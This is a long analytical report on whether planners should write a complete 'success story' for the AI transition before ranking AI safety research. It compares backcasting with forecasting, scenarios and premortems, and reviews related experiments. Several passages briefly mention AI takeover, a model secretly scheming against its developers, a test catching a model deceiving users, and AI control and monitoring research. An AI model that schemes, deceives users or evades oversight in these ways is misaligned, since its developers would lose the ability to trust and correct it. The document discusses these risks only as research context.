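# Backcasting from a Successful AI Transition as a Way to Set Research Priorities

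## What backcasting is and what the requirement demands

Backcasting is a planning method in which people describe a future they want and work backward to the present, asking at each point what must have happened just before. It grew out of energy studies. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) describes it as a common approach to sustainability problems that require transformative change.

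Some people who work on AI risk want to use backcasting to decide which research comes first. In the strongest version, the specification requirement, a planner must write a complete success story before ranking any research. A success story is an account of how the arrival of very powerful AI could end well. Weaker versions require much less, and most people who recommend writing such stories have a weaker version in mind.

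Moving house is a small example of the method. Suppose a family has to be out of its rented flat and into a new house by the evening of 30 June. For the furniture to arrive that evening, a van has to leave that morning, so someone must have booked it and packed the boxes. To get into the new house, the family needs the keys, so the purchase must have gone through. The landlord wants two months' notice, so the family has to send a letter by the end of April. The letter is more urgent than the boxes, but a family planning forward from today would probably start with the boxes, because people associate moving with packing.

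### Forecasts, scenarios and premortems

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to the study of the future, classifies studies by whether their users want to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. Backcasting belongs to the third category.

Forecasting estimates what is likely to happen. According to *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the British government's science office, most forecasting models project past trends forward and assume that the system will keep working the same way, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the system changes. The family might forecast, from how the last few weekends went, that it will finish packing on 4 July. That is useful to know, but it doesn't include a way to finish sooner. Backcasting starts from the 30 June date and works out the steps that would meet it, whether or not the family is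 likely to take them. The manual recommends backcasting to counter "present bias", the habit of planning from current circumstances.

Scenario planning considers several futures without choosing one. Convergence Analysis, which studies AI strategy, defines it as a set of methods for evaluating strategies across plausible futures. Our family would consider a purchase that closes on time, one that closes two weeks late and one that collapses, and might then rent a storage unit by the week because that is tolerable in all three cases. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* does this for AI policy with five scenarios, ranging from a new slump in the field to an intelligence explosion.

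The number of scenarios grows quickly as uncertainties are added. Two uncertainties with three values each give nine combinations, which a person can think through one at a time. Convergence Analysis cites a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 uncertainties, which yield more than 15 million combinations; the researchers had to survey experts and use a computer to reduce these to four. Backcasting avoids this problem by following a mainline, the one path from the present to the outcome that the planner treats as the default. The family's mainline runs through the letter, the keys and the van. The family can keep a storage unit in reserve, but it decides what to do this week by following the mainline.

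In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and lists the reasons. This requires an existing plan, whereas backcasting is a way to produce one.

Practitioners sometimes mix scenario building with backcasting. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in which 21 experts built scenarios for 2045 and then backcast policies from two of them. The participants had not chosen either future as desirable, and the organisers concede that working backward under those constraints was conceptually difficult. The exercise therefore differs considerably from backcasting as this report uses the term, which starts from a future that somebody wants.

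### Why research on the AI transition is hard to rank

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to match and then exceed people at most important work. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues name three severe risks in it: takeover by AI systems whose goals differ from ours, wars arising from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group of people. Much of the technical research is on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. Other work aims to protect AI models from theft or to check whether countries keep agreements about AI. These efforts compete for the same researchers and money.

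The family can rank its tasks because people have moved house before. Friends remember what they forgot, and the removal firm knows how long a three-bedroom flat takes. Nobody has been through an AI transition, so, as Convergence Analysis points out, forecasters can't start as they normally do from a base rate, which is how often similar events turned out one way or the other. Forecasters' record on smaller AI questions is not strong either. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that the site's predictions only narrowly beat chance. A second analysis, of different questions, found better results for Metaculus but agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than most. In another tournament, experts and practised forecasters debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without converging.

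There is also little feedback along the way. *Playing in the dark* compares AI safety researchers to the American defence analysts who managed a war by casualty statistics, sortie rates and kill ratios, and watched the numbers improve while the war was lost. On this view, a good benchmark result is little evidence that the transition is going well. That seems too strong as a general rule, since we learn something from a test that catches a model deceiving its users, but no current measurement shows how far we are from the final outcome.

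So researchers have to rank projects by argument, and a success story is one form the argument can take. The same ignorance also makes the story hard to write. RAND (2025) calls backcasting powerful but warns that the changes AI makes possible may be too large to imagine. The organisers of its workshop added a historical perspective for that reason.

A planner could instead start from the outcomes to avoid. *Defusing AGI Danger* proposes thinking of safety work as disrupting the stories in which things go badly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) Convergence Analysis prefers the positive framing, arguing that it is usually easier to work out how to bring about one outcome than how to avoid several. It gives the example of chess beginners, who often do better by learning one standard arrangement of pieces than by memorising every opening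 trap. But that arrangement has been tested in many games, so a beginner can trust it without understanding why it works. No path through the AI transition has been tested in this way, so the planner has to understand every step.

### Gate, audit or prompt

Taken as a gate, the requirement forbids ranking anything until a complete story exists. A family following this rule would not say whether the landlord's letter matters more than the boxes until it had planned the whole move on paper. Nobody appears to defend the gate in print as a rule for AI research, although two texts could be mistaken for defences of it.

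*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a proposal by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it works. The AI Futures Project, the research group that published it and the forecast *AI 2027*, calls this "a bar that we think proposals should meet." The group compares it to the blueprint and cost estimates that a building firm submits with a bid. A client may reasonably refuse to consider a bid without them, though they aren't enough to win the contract. The bar therefore seems to be a condition for being considered, but it is for policy proposals, and mainly for grand plans. A policy meant only as a marginal improvement doesn't have to change how the story ends, and the group says that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing.

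The other is *What's the short timeline plan?* by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who says that AI models are becoming capable enough "that acting without a clear plan is irresponsible". His complaint is with AI companies, and he wants them to publish detailed plans that outsiders can criticise. He then sets research priorities in a way that a gate would forbid. His two minimum conditions are that the companies keep their models safe from theft and that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not successfully scheming, that is, secretly working against its developers. He uses these conditions to sort research into a layer that any plan needs and a second layer of lower priority, while admitting that his plan is inconsistent in several places.

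The requirement is much less demanding as an audit, in which people continue their existing work, write a story, and check the work against it. The family has been packing for weeks when it works backward from 30 June and discovers that nobody has asked the council for a parking space for the van. Most of the published support is for something like this. The AI Futures Project gives an example from its own writing. It wanted the United States and China, in the story, to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that outperformed the best human programmers. It then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying it, and that much of this technology did not exist. The project put a crash programme for verification earlier in the story, and gave verification a higher priority in reality too.

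Hobbhahn likewise called writing his plan "a good exercise for prioritization". In *You should think about what needs to go right*, a researcher works backward through four layers, from a good world to the main threats to it, then to developments that would counter those threats, then to actions. The researcher had been missing the third layer, which covers good things that need to exist rather than disasters that must be prevented. Adding it made the researcher far more enthusiastic about defensive acceleration, or speeding up the technologies that protect people ahead of those that threaten them. These reports come from people who liked the exercise, and they show that writing a story can change someone's priorities, but not that the new priorities are better.

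Convergence Analysis would run the audit against several stories. It asks people in AI governance to state their preferred strategies explicitly, and suggests favouring work that helps under more than one strategy when none is clearly best.

The weakest form of the requirement is to ask how each project would help. *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* gives the clearest defence of it. Its example is research on cheaper monitoring, which is part of AI control, the effort to get useful work safely out of AI systems that people cannot fully trust. The story is roughly that cheaper monitoring is easier for companies to adopt, companies that adopt it can safely use more capable systems, and those systems can do useful work before anyone builds something far more dangerous. Each step can be challenged, for example by asking whether companies will pay attention to outside research.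 The author doesn't expect events to follow the story, but considers it a very bad sign if a researcher can't imagine even one.

A prompt of this kind can rule out projects, but it can't rank the ones that remain. The same essay lays out a sound chain from talking to friends and family about extinction risk, through public opinion and politicians, to an international agreement, then notes that something else might be a far better use of the time. To compare the options, it uses a separate rule of thumb: each step away from the people who decide reduces impact by perhaps a factor of five to ten.

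### How much detail counts as a story

The least detailed story is just a named end state, such as "in the new house by 30 June". For AI, Convergence Analysis proposes existential security, a condition in which the risk of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) is negligible indefinitely, or at least for long enough to plan the future carefully. A low annual risk is not enough, because it accumulates. In an earlier post, the group calculates that a steady 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63 percent over a century.

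A theory of victory combines such an end state with a plausible strategy for reaching it. Convergence Analysis discusses three: an international moratorium on advanced AI, a single well-controlled AI system or agency with the power to enforce safety, and defensive acceleration. The strategy has to tell people what to do, so "we get lucky" doesn't qualify. It should also work across different futures, so the group expects a good theory of victory to be a set of conditionals of the form "in this situation, pursue that end by these means." This is hard to reconcile with the demand for one complete path, because a family with a good set of conditionals may have no single moving plan.

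The next level is a chain of steps, like the monitoring example or the sequence from letter to van. A chain shows what depends on what, but usually leaves out when things happen and who else is acting.

The highest level is a dated scenario with actors and quantities. The family writes down who drives, how many cubic metres the van holds, and what time the old tenants leave. *AI 2027* is a scenario of this kind, and so is the same group's later *AI 2040*, which Lawfare introduced as an example of scenario scrutiny. Quantities can change the consequences of a decision. In one situation that the AI Futures Project takes from *AI 2027*, an American company suspects that its best system is misaligned while a Chinese rival is two months behind. If the rival were two years behind, the company could shut the system down without losing the lead. The drawback of so much detail is that readers can't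 easily tell which details are load-bearing, meaning that the plan would need a major change if they turned out to be wrong, and which are incidental.

The requirement's strength and its level of detail vary independently. A gate that required only a named end state would delay people by an afternoon at most, while one that required a dated scenario could stop the ranking of research for as long as people disagreed about the dates. Even a prompt becomes a burden if every small project has to answer it with a book-length scenario.

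### Two rival predictions

If writing complete stories exposes gaps, as its advocates predict, people who write out a whole path should find missing steps that equally well-informed people overlook when arguing in general terms, and then change their work as a result. The verification programme is the kind of missing step these advocates have in mind.

The rival prediction is that stories cause anchoring, meaning that people stay too close to the path they wrote even when the evidence calls for leaving it. The AI Futures Project makes this prediction about its own method and calls anchoring "perhaps the biggest risk" of writing a scenario. It cites the simulation heuristic, the tendency to judge events more likely when they are easy to imagine. A future is easy to imagine after months spent describing it. The project's remedy is to write many scenarios and to prefer policies that would also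 work in other plausible worlds.

Its treatment of legal liability for AI companies shows that the two effects can be hard to tell apart. In a story about a race between two countries and a misaligned system, liability law has almost no effect at the decisive moment, so the policy seems to have a gap. But the group grants that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could reject the story and keep the policy. Whether the writer has found a gap in the policy or merely become attached to a story depends on how likely the story was to begin with.

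Both predictions could be true. In that case, it matters how much of what a planner learns on one path applies to others. If the family's purchase falls through in June, they can still use the packed boxes for the next house, but not the parking permit for 30 June.

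## The argument for writing the whole story first, and its weak premises

Anyone assessing the gate has to piece together the argument for it from arguments for its weaker versions. The argument is roughly as follows. Research on the AI transition is valuable only as part of some path from the present to a good outcome. Missing steps in that path go unnoticed until someone writes the whole path down. Writing it takes less effort than the misdirected work it would prevent. So planners should write the story first and then rank research.

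The gate depends on a strict reading of these premises. None of them holds up very well under that reading, though all are plausible if we read them loosely.

### Work has value through a path

Research on protecting AI models from theft, for example, matters mainly because a thief could do harm with a stolen model, or because a company that expects theft has less reason to slow down for safety. The research is worthwhile only if it leads, through a series of further steps, to people being all right. Put this way, the premise is close to a truism: work intended to bring about an outcome is worth whatever it adds to the chance of that outcome.

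People usually justify research by a failure it would prevent. AI control is meant to stop people losing control of their systems, and rules on deployment are meant to stop a company releasing a dangerous model. These justifications come easily because a specific disaster is easier to describe, and less controversial, than a specific success. The case for thinking about success anyway starts from an asymmetry. Humanity has to avoid all of the many ways to lose but needs only one of the many ways to win.

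The asymmetry applies only to failures that close some routes and leave others open. If the great powers can't agree on a moratorium, for example, people working on defensive acceleration can carry on. Our family can move its furniture with a van, a removal firm or four friends with estate cars, and needs only one of these to work, but all three are useless if the new house floods. An AI takeover would likewise end every route at once, so a success story has to include something that helps prevent it.

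The asymmetry also counts against the gate. If there are many routes and one is enough, the first route written out in full probably won't be the one that happens. A project's value is then its contribution across all the routes, so a planner who has written out only one can rank projects wrongly even if everything they wrote about that route is correct.

Suppose success requires a shared step, keeping the best models secure, which has a probability of 0.5. It also requires at least one of two further steps, an international agreement or a technical breakthrough in alignment, each with a probability of 0.4. A funder can add 0.1 to the probability of any one step.

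A planner who has written only the agreement route gives it a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Work on the agreement would raise that to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and work on security would raise it to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the planner puts the agreement first. If the planner counts both routes, the chance that at least one of the further steps works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the total is 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32. Work on security now helps more, raising the total to 0.384, while work on the agreement raises it to 0.35.

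| Where the extra 0.1 goes | Gain, agreement route only | Gain, both routes |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Security (the shared step) | 0.04 | 0.064 |

The ranking has reversed, and security is now worth about twice as much as the agreement. With the breakthrough as a backup, the agreement matters only if the breakthrough fails, whereas security helps on both routes. The planner discovered this by adding one line about a second route, and could have spent another year adding detail to the agreement route without discovering it.

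The calculation assumes that the three steps are independent. If the agreement and the breakthrough always succeed or fail together, perhaps because both depend on how seriously governments take the risk, the second route adds nothing and the original ranking returns. But only strong dependence restores that ranking. If the extra chance of an agreement is spread evenly over the cases that would otherwise have had none, security stays ahead unless the breakthrough happens in more than about 86 percent of the cases where the agreement does.

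A defender of the gate could answer that the planner should write out both routes. That would work, but each new route takes as long to write as the last, and to find the shared step, the planner only needed to know that both routes pass through it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth looks for such shared bottlenecks without fully planning any route.

Some work, such as training more researchers or learning how models reach their outputs, also seems useful on almost any route, so one can rank it highly without a story. The reply is that calling work "generally useful" can be an excuse for not thinking. Rapid growth can damage a research community, and a better understanding of models can help people build more dangerous ones. Someone who has never asked what the work is building up to will be slow to notice these harms. This seems to me a good reason to ask that question, which is all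 that the prompt requires.

Researchers can also set priorities by working forward from the present. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. He thought that it was conceivable, that nobody would know how to align it, and that building it wouldn't necessarily make the problem more approachable, so understanding this case was a natural priority. He rejected the view that meaningful work has to wait until we know more about what powerful AI will look like. Morgan S (2026) looks back on the essay after ten years in *Prosaic AI alignment* and calls it a foundational text for what became more or less the standard way of thinking in the field. That influence doesn't prove Christiano chose well, but he was able to choose a priority from a likely starting point and an unsolved problem, without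 describing how the transition would end.

### Missing steps stay hidden

Researchers drift towards problems they know how to start on, even when other problems matter more, and they often don't notice. Thinking through what it would take to solve the whole problem is a plausible remedy, because it forces them to look at the parts their current work doesn't address.

Some of these parts are large. Even if developers learn to give an AI any values they like, somebody still has to choose the values, and it isn't clear that humanity has a coherent set to offer. Even if researchers can read all of an AI's reasoning, a world full of extremely competent artificial agents might still be unsafe for people. And if control methods work at a modest cost, companies will still need a reason to use them.

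But researchers can find these gaps without a complete path. They can suppose that an existing line of research succeeds and ask what problems would remain. An even simpler method is to check who is doing what, just as the family could discover that they lack a parking permit by asking at breakfast who has rung the council. *Path to victory*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for honesty about progress and about which problems people have really dealt with, since one way to lose is for nobody to fill a vital gap.

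So the strict premise is false, because people find some missing steps without writing the path. The best reply is that people notice other gaps only when they put the steps in order. One example is the crash programme for verification in the AI Futures Project's story. Someone listing useful technologies could easily have included verification. The story added a deadline, because the technology had to exist before the two countries could make the agreement that relied on it. A list of who is doing what has no deadlines. Even so, the group could have found this deadline by writing only the part from the verification programme to the agreement, without describing the world in 2060.

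A complete story can also hide a gap. A reader in a hurry may not notice that "By spring the alignment team had solved the problem" leaves out how they solved it. A researcher who is fond of an easy project can write a story in which that project is the bottleneck, and can write another if a colleague objects. This is a reason to want plans that outsiders can criticise, as Hobbhahn does, since the writer is the person least likely to see the weak sentence. Detail may make the problem worse if it makes a story more convincing than it should be, but experiments would have to test whether it does.

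### Writing is cheaper than misdirected work

Suppose 40 percent of a research budget goes to work that turns out to be useful. If writing a story takes 10 percent of the budget, 90 percent remains for research. To produce as much useful work as before, 44.4 percent of that remainder (0.40 ÷ 0.90) must be useful. The story therefore has to raise the useful share by only about 4.4 percentage points to make up for the research it displaces.

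If the story takes half the budget, the useful share of the remaining research has to rise from 40 percent to 80 percent to produce as much useful work as before. In general, if the story takes a fraction *c* of the budget, the useful share has to rise from *u* to *u* ÷ (1 − *c*). Here, if the story takes more than 60 percent of the budget, the planner ends up with less useful work than before, even if all the remaining research is useful.

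The gate and the audit differ greatly on this measure. If an organisation with 100 researchers asks two of them to spend a year on a story while the others carry on, it gives up 2 percent of that year's work and needs the useful share to rise by 0.8 points. If the other 98 have to wait for the story, the organisation loses the whole year. That is 20 percent of a five-year research period, and the useful share has to be 10 points higher in the remaining four years to make up for it.

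These calculations assume that the story can only help, but it could also lead people to work on a path that never happens. Suppose again that writing the story takes 10 percent of the budget, but that the useful share rises to 60 percent if the story is roughly right and falls to 30 percent if it isn't. To break even, the planner needs the story to have about a 48 percent chance of being roughly right. No dated scenario has close to that chance of coming true in its details. But "roughly right" can mean something more modest, such as being correct that verification should start early, and a planner may reasonably expect a better than even chance of that.

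The 40 percent is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks that only 5 percent of current research is useful should expect to get more useful research by spending half the budget on a story, as long as more than 10 percent of the remaining research is then useful. Pessimists about existing research should therefore be much more willing to stop and plan, and much of the disagreement about the gate may come from differing views of how good the existing research is.

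### The hazard of assuming success

*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises the 2022 post "Death with Dignity" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to that summary, Yudkowsky thinks humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work. But his post also warns against one way of planning for success.

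He worries about people reasoning that if an assumption is false we are all dead anyway, so they may as well plan as though it is true. People usually make more than one such assumption. They assume that alignment will turn out to be fairly easy, then that the leading company will be careful, then that governments will act in time. If each assumption has a probability of 0.3 and they are independent, all three hold with a probability of 0.027. A project that raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points only if all three hold adds about half a point overall. This is less than the full point added by a project that raises the chance of survival by only 2 points in circumstances with a probability of 0.5.

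Yudkowsky's alternative is to try to improve the log odds of survival, the logarithm of the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. On this scale, going from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts about as much as going from 50 percent to 67 percent, so someone with a very low estimate still has something to work for. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why he thinks people need this. Those who believe that nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, and adopting rosier beliefs to cheer themselves up would lead to poor predictions and decisions.

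*Don't die with dignity* accepts his first two claims for the sake of argument but objects to the attitude. It recommends playing to your outs, which means putting effort where it can affect the outcome. In card games, an out is a card that would turn a losing position into a winning one. A player who can win only if the next card is an ace should play as though it will be, because with any other card they lose however they play.

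This is correct for the card player because the player knows the deck and knows that the hand is otherwise lost. Knowing the deck lets the player count the outs, but nobody has a reliable list of the ways the AI transition could go well. And if the hand is not otherwise lost, a desperate play can lose a game that ordinary play would have won. Similarly, someone certain of doom might back a drastic gamble that makes things worse if that certainty is mistaken.

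Backcasting has a further problem even if the planner avoids comfortable assumptions, because the worlds where success usually happens can differ from those where effort most improves the chance of success. Suppose alignment is easy with a probability of 0.2, in which case humanity survives 90 percent of the time, and hard with a probability of 0.8, in which case it survives 10 percent of the time. Easy alignment then accounts for 0.18 of the total 0.26 chance of survival, or 69 percent. A planner who imagines a typical success and works backward will therefore usually describe a world where alignment was easy and there is little left to do. If extra research raises survival in that world from 90 to 92 percent, it adds 0.004 to the overall chance of survival. If the same effort raises survival in the hard world from 10 to 15 percent, it adds 0.04, ten times as much.

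Holden Karnofsky has written two success stories, both of which rely on a leading AI company and a standards-and-monitoring organisation making many good choices. In *Success without dignity*, he says that such stories aren't our only hope, and that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the communities working on the risk hardly grow at all. This conflicts with another argument for writing stories, that if humanity succeeds it will probably be because somebody had a plan and people followed it. If Karnofsky is right, some successes will involve no such plan, and a planner who works backward from one of them will find that it depended mostly on luck.

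### When the goal misleads the search

The arguments so far assume that keeping the goal in view helps people to reach it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, the computer scientists Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested a case in which it doesn't. They simulated a robot in a maze, steered by a small neural network. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest walls, and four showed the rough direction of the exit. An evolutionary algorithm produced the networks by scoring each one on a run through the maze, then making modified copies of the high scorers and scoring those in turn.

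Lehman and Stanley compared two scoring rules and kept everything else the same. The first rewarded a robot for finishing close to the exit. The second, novelty search, rewarded it for finishing somewhere new. Its score was the average distance from the robot's final position to the nearest positions where other robots had finished. The exit did not affect this score, although the program stopped when a robot reached it. As a check, they also ran the algorithm with random scores.

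| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

Even in the medium maze, where both rules always succeeded, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the closeness rule about 56,000. The hard maze has dead ends that stop near the exit, and a robot has to move well away from the exit before it can get there. Under the closeness rule, robots got stuck in the dead ends and did no better than under random scores. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a finger trap, the woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens when you push them together. They argue that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to identify the intermediate steps in advance.

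The losing rule rewarded robots for being close to the exit in a straight line, which isn't backcasting. Someone backcasting with a map of the maze could start at the exit and trace the route backward, and the dead ends would do no harm. The result is instead evidence against ranking research by how much its products resemble the final goal. If the goal is a very capable AI that behaves well, a funder who ranks research this way might favour whatever makes today's models look well behaved, which could be a dead end. A written path might help here, because it can include a step that leads away from the goal for a while.

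Backcasting then depends on whether the planner knows the steps that lead to the goal. Researchers in evolutionary computing had sometimes got their algorithms past dead ends by designing a sequence of easier tasks, each building on the last, which is about as close as the field comes to backcasting. Lehman and Stanley object that this requires intimate knowledge of the problem, and that for ambitious goals the right sequence may be impossible to work out beforehand. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of the AI transition. A planner who fills in the unknown steps with guesses about the general direction of success may get stuck in dead ends, as the robots did.

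Novelty search itself carries over less well. The successful runs in the hard maze took about 35,000 trials on average, and failed trials had almost no consequences, whereas there will be only one AI transition. The method also needed an enclosed maze. When Lehman and Stanley opened up the maze, robots could earn novelty by wandering off in slightly different directions outside it, and novelty search failed 95 times in 100. Research is more like the open maze, because researchers can write any number of new papers that lead nowhere in particular. Rewarding originality makes more sense for small, cheap experiments in a well-defined area, where someone can quickly tell whether a result is good.

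### Paying for several approaches at once

A planner who doesn't know how to reach a goal can keep the goal fixed and fund several attempts at it. The economist Richard Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, studied when the US Air Force should do this. He concluded that the case is clearest when the Air Force wants a large advance, when it is considerably uncertain which alternative is best, when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system, and when early work can substantially reduce the uncertainty. It may then even be sensible, he wrote, to develop several systems completely and test them before awarding the production contract.

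Invented numbers can illustrate the attraction. Suppose there are three designs, each with an independent 30 percent chance of working. Full development costs 10 units, and a prototype costs 1 and reliably shows whether the design works. Developing one design without a prototype costs 10 units and succeeds 30 percent of the time. Building all three prototypes and developing one that works succeeds 65.7 percent of the time. This costs 9.6 units on average, because the buyer pays for full development only if a prototype works. If each prototype cost 5 units, the average would be 21.6.

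Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that supporting more approaches is more worthwhile when the potential benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. Both conditions seem to apply to alignment. But the returns diminish. In the example, the second design adds 21 points to the chance of success, and a fifth would add about 7. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* describes a model in which uncertainty justifies some duplication, but competing firms can end up with too much of it. AI safety groups compete for funding and attention rather than a patent, and several may well crowd into the same promising area.

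Nelson's argument is a serious objection to the gate because it makes choosing late a reasonable policy. A bridge designer mostly has to choose well from known methods and can draw the whole bridge before construction starts. Someone developing a new kind of fighter aircraft has to find out which methods work well, and a complete plan at the start would fix decisions that later tests could inform. AI safety looks more like the aircraft. But the Air Force knew what it wanted the aircraft to do, so parallel research still needs a stated goal and some way to tell which attempts are getting closer to it.

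For some AI research, early tests can show which approaches are worth continuing. A team can try a monitoring method on existing models in a few months, for a tiny fraction of what it would cost a company to adopt it everywhere, and drop it if it misses too much. Methods for aligning systems more capable than people are much harder to prototype cheaply, because a method that works on a weaker system may fail on a more capable one. Funders of that work must either keep several approaches going for much longer, at closer to the cost of full development, or choose between them by argument.

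## Experiments on imagining that success or failure has already happened

When early tests can't settle which research to fund, the decision depends on how well people argue about the future. Psychologists have studied an easy way to improve such arguments called prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as though it had already happened. Backcasting does this with a success. Most of the experiments assume a failure instead, because they developed from the premortem, and only a few compare imagined success with imagined failure.

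### How a premortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein made the exercise popular with a short magazine article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes, everyone independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one new reason each until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

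In a premortem, our family would imagine at breakfast in April that it is the evening of 30 June and the sofa is on the pavement. Someone might explain that nobody measured the new front door. In a preparade, the family would imagine that the sofa is in the living room and explain how it got there. A preparade is close to backcasting, but it requires only a list of reasons, while backcasting puts the steps in order.

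In one of Klein's two examples from real projects, a team was preparing software for military air-campaign planners. During the premortem, a member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem helped because people felt free to share what they already knew, not because imagining the future led them to discover anything, so someone who writes a success story alone won't get this benefit.

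The other example is closer to what advocates of backcasting hope for. A senior executive realised that a research team would have too little time to prepare its business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints during the 90-minute kickoff meeting. A deadline was also the missing item when the AI Futures Project moved its verification programme earlier.

### Where the 30 percent figure comes from

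Klein supports the method with one experiment, which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The experimenters did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein writes that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%," but as Collins points out in *The premortem*, the experiment did not measure that.

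*Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a later study of how clinics could help patients stop smoking, goes further and credits the 1989 experiment with a 30 percent gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. The experiment's finding was about the length of people's lists, not their ability to predict the future.

Suppose the family lists ten ways the move could go wrong, and four of them are real dangers. A premortem would lengthen the list to thirteen, but counting the items doesn't show how many of the extra three are real dangers. If the extra items are as likely to be real as the first ten, the list now has about five real dangers, and Klein's version is right. If none of them is real, the family still has four real dangers and has to find them in a longer list.

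It is also unclear what produced the extra reasons. The comparison Collins describes changes both certainty and timing, because one event is certain and in the past while the other is uncertain and in the future. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could also ask the family to explain why the purchase *will* fall through in June, so that the failure is certain but still to come. A fourth version could ask why it *may have* fallen through yesterday, when nobody has rung the solicitor to check.

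Collins's summary emphasises certainty, whereas Klein's definition of prospective hindsight mentions only that the event has already occurred. If certainty is enough, a planner can assume that success is certain and ask how it will happen, without pretending to be living in 2045.

Some evidence suggests that time matters by itself. In a 1973 experiment by Bavelas, one group wrote the itinerary of a six-week trip to Europe that a professor "will take", and another group did the same for a trip the professor "took". The second group's itineraries were more detailed and more sensible. Both wordings treat the trip as settled, although a reader may reasonably feel that a future trip could still be cancelled. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, participants imagined themselves or someone else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. The researchers concluded that people's explanations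 shift over time in how stable the causes are. So the change of tense probably has some effect, but I wouldn't assign it any particular share of the 30 percent.

### Premortems against other ways of criticising a plan

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, gave 178 university students a plan for responding to an outbreak of H1N1 flu. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) lists five conditions: a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a general critique and a control. Collins reports that the premortem lowered confidence in the plan by about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students went on to think of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group, so a team that stops before that step may only become less confident.

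Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Nobody carried out the flu plan, so there was no outcome to compare with the students' ratings. Many plans are worse than their authors think, so lowering confidence is a reasonable aim, but an exercise that made people doubt a good plan would look just as successful on this measure.

The best evidence on the quality of reasons comes from Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned them to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Every team got the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

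Senior faculty members then scored the results without knowing which method had produced them. They rated each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each change to the plan for creativity and usefulness. An item counted as high quality if it scored above 70 on both its scales. The premortem teams produced more high-quality risks and better changes.

The experiment also had something like a right answer, because its scenario came from a historical case in which the original planners had missed some potentially catastrophic risks. The premortem teams identified more of these risks than the brainstorming teams did, which is much closer to correctly identifying reasons than anything in the 1989 experiment. But the 101 participants formed at most 25 teams of that size, all working on one case. The comparison was also with brainstorming, so the result doesn't show whether a team that assumed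 success would have found the same risks.

Another experiment measured how well people carried out their plans. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 members of Michigan Tech's officer training corps worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of reviewing plans for the other half. With the premortem, teams made fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach. Using the premortem did not make the course take longer overall.

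The drop in fixation is relevant to anchoring, because a short exercise that makes people less attached to their first idea could help someone who has just spent months writing a success story. But a team in a field challenge finds out almost at once that its approach isn't working, and can try another. Someone working on the AI transition could stay fixated for years without getting such a clear signal.

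### Assumed success against assumed failure

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott compared the two assumptions directly in *Premortem*, where they call a preparade a "promortem". They asked 53 students to imagine an email from the university's IT department saying that there may have been a security breach and that anyone who didn't change their password within five days would lose access to the network. The students rated their confidence in a plan for this situation from 0 to 100. Some then explained why the plan had completely failed, others explained why it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. All of them then rated their confidence again.

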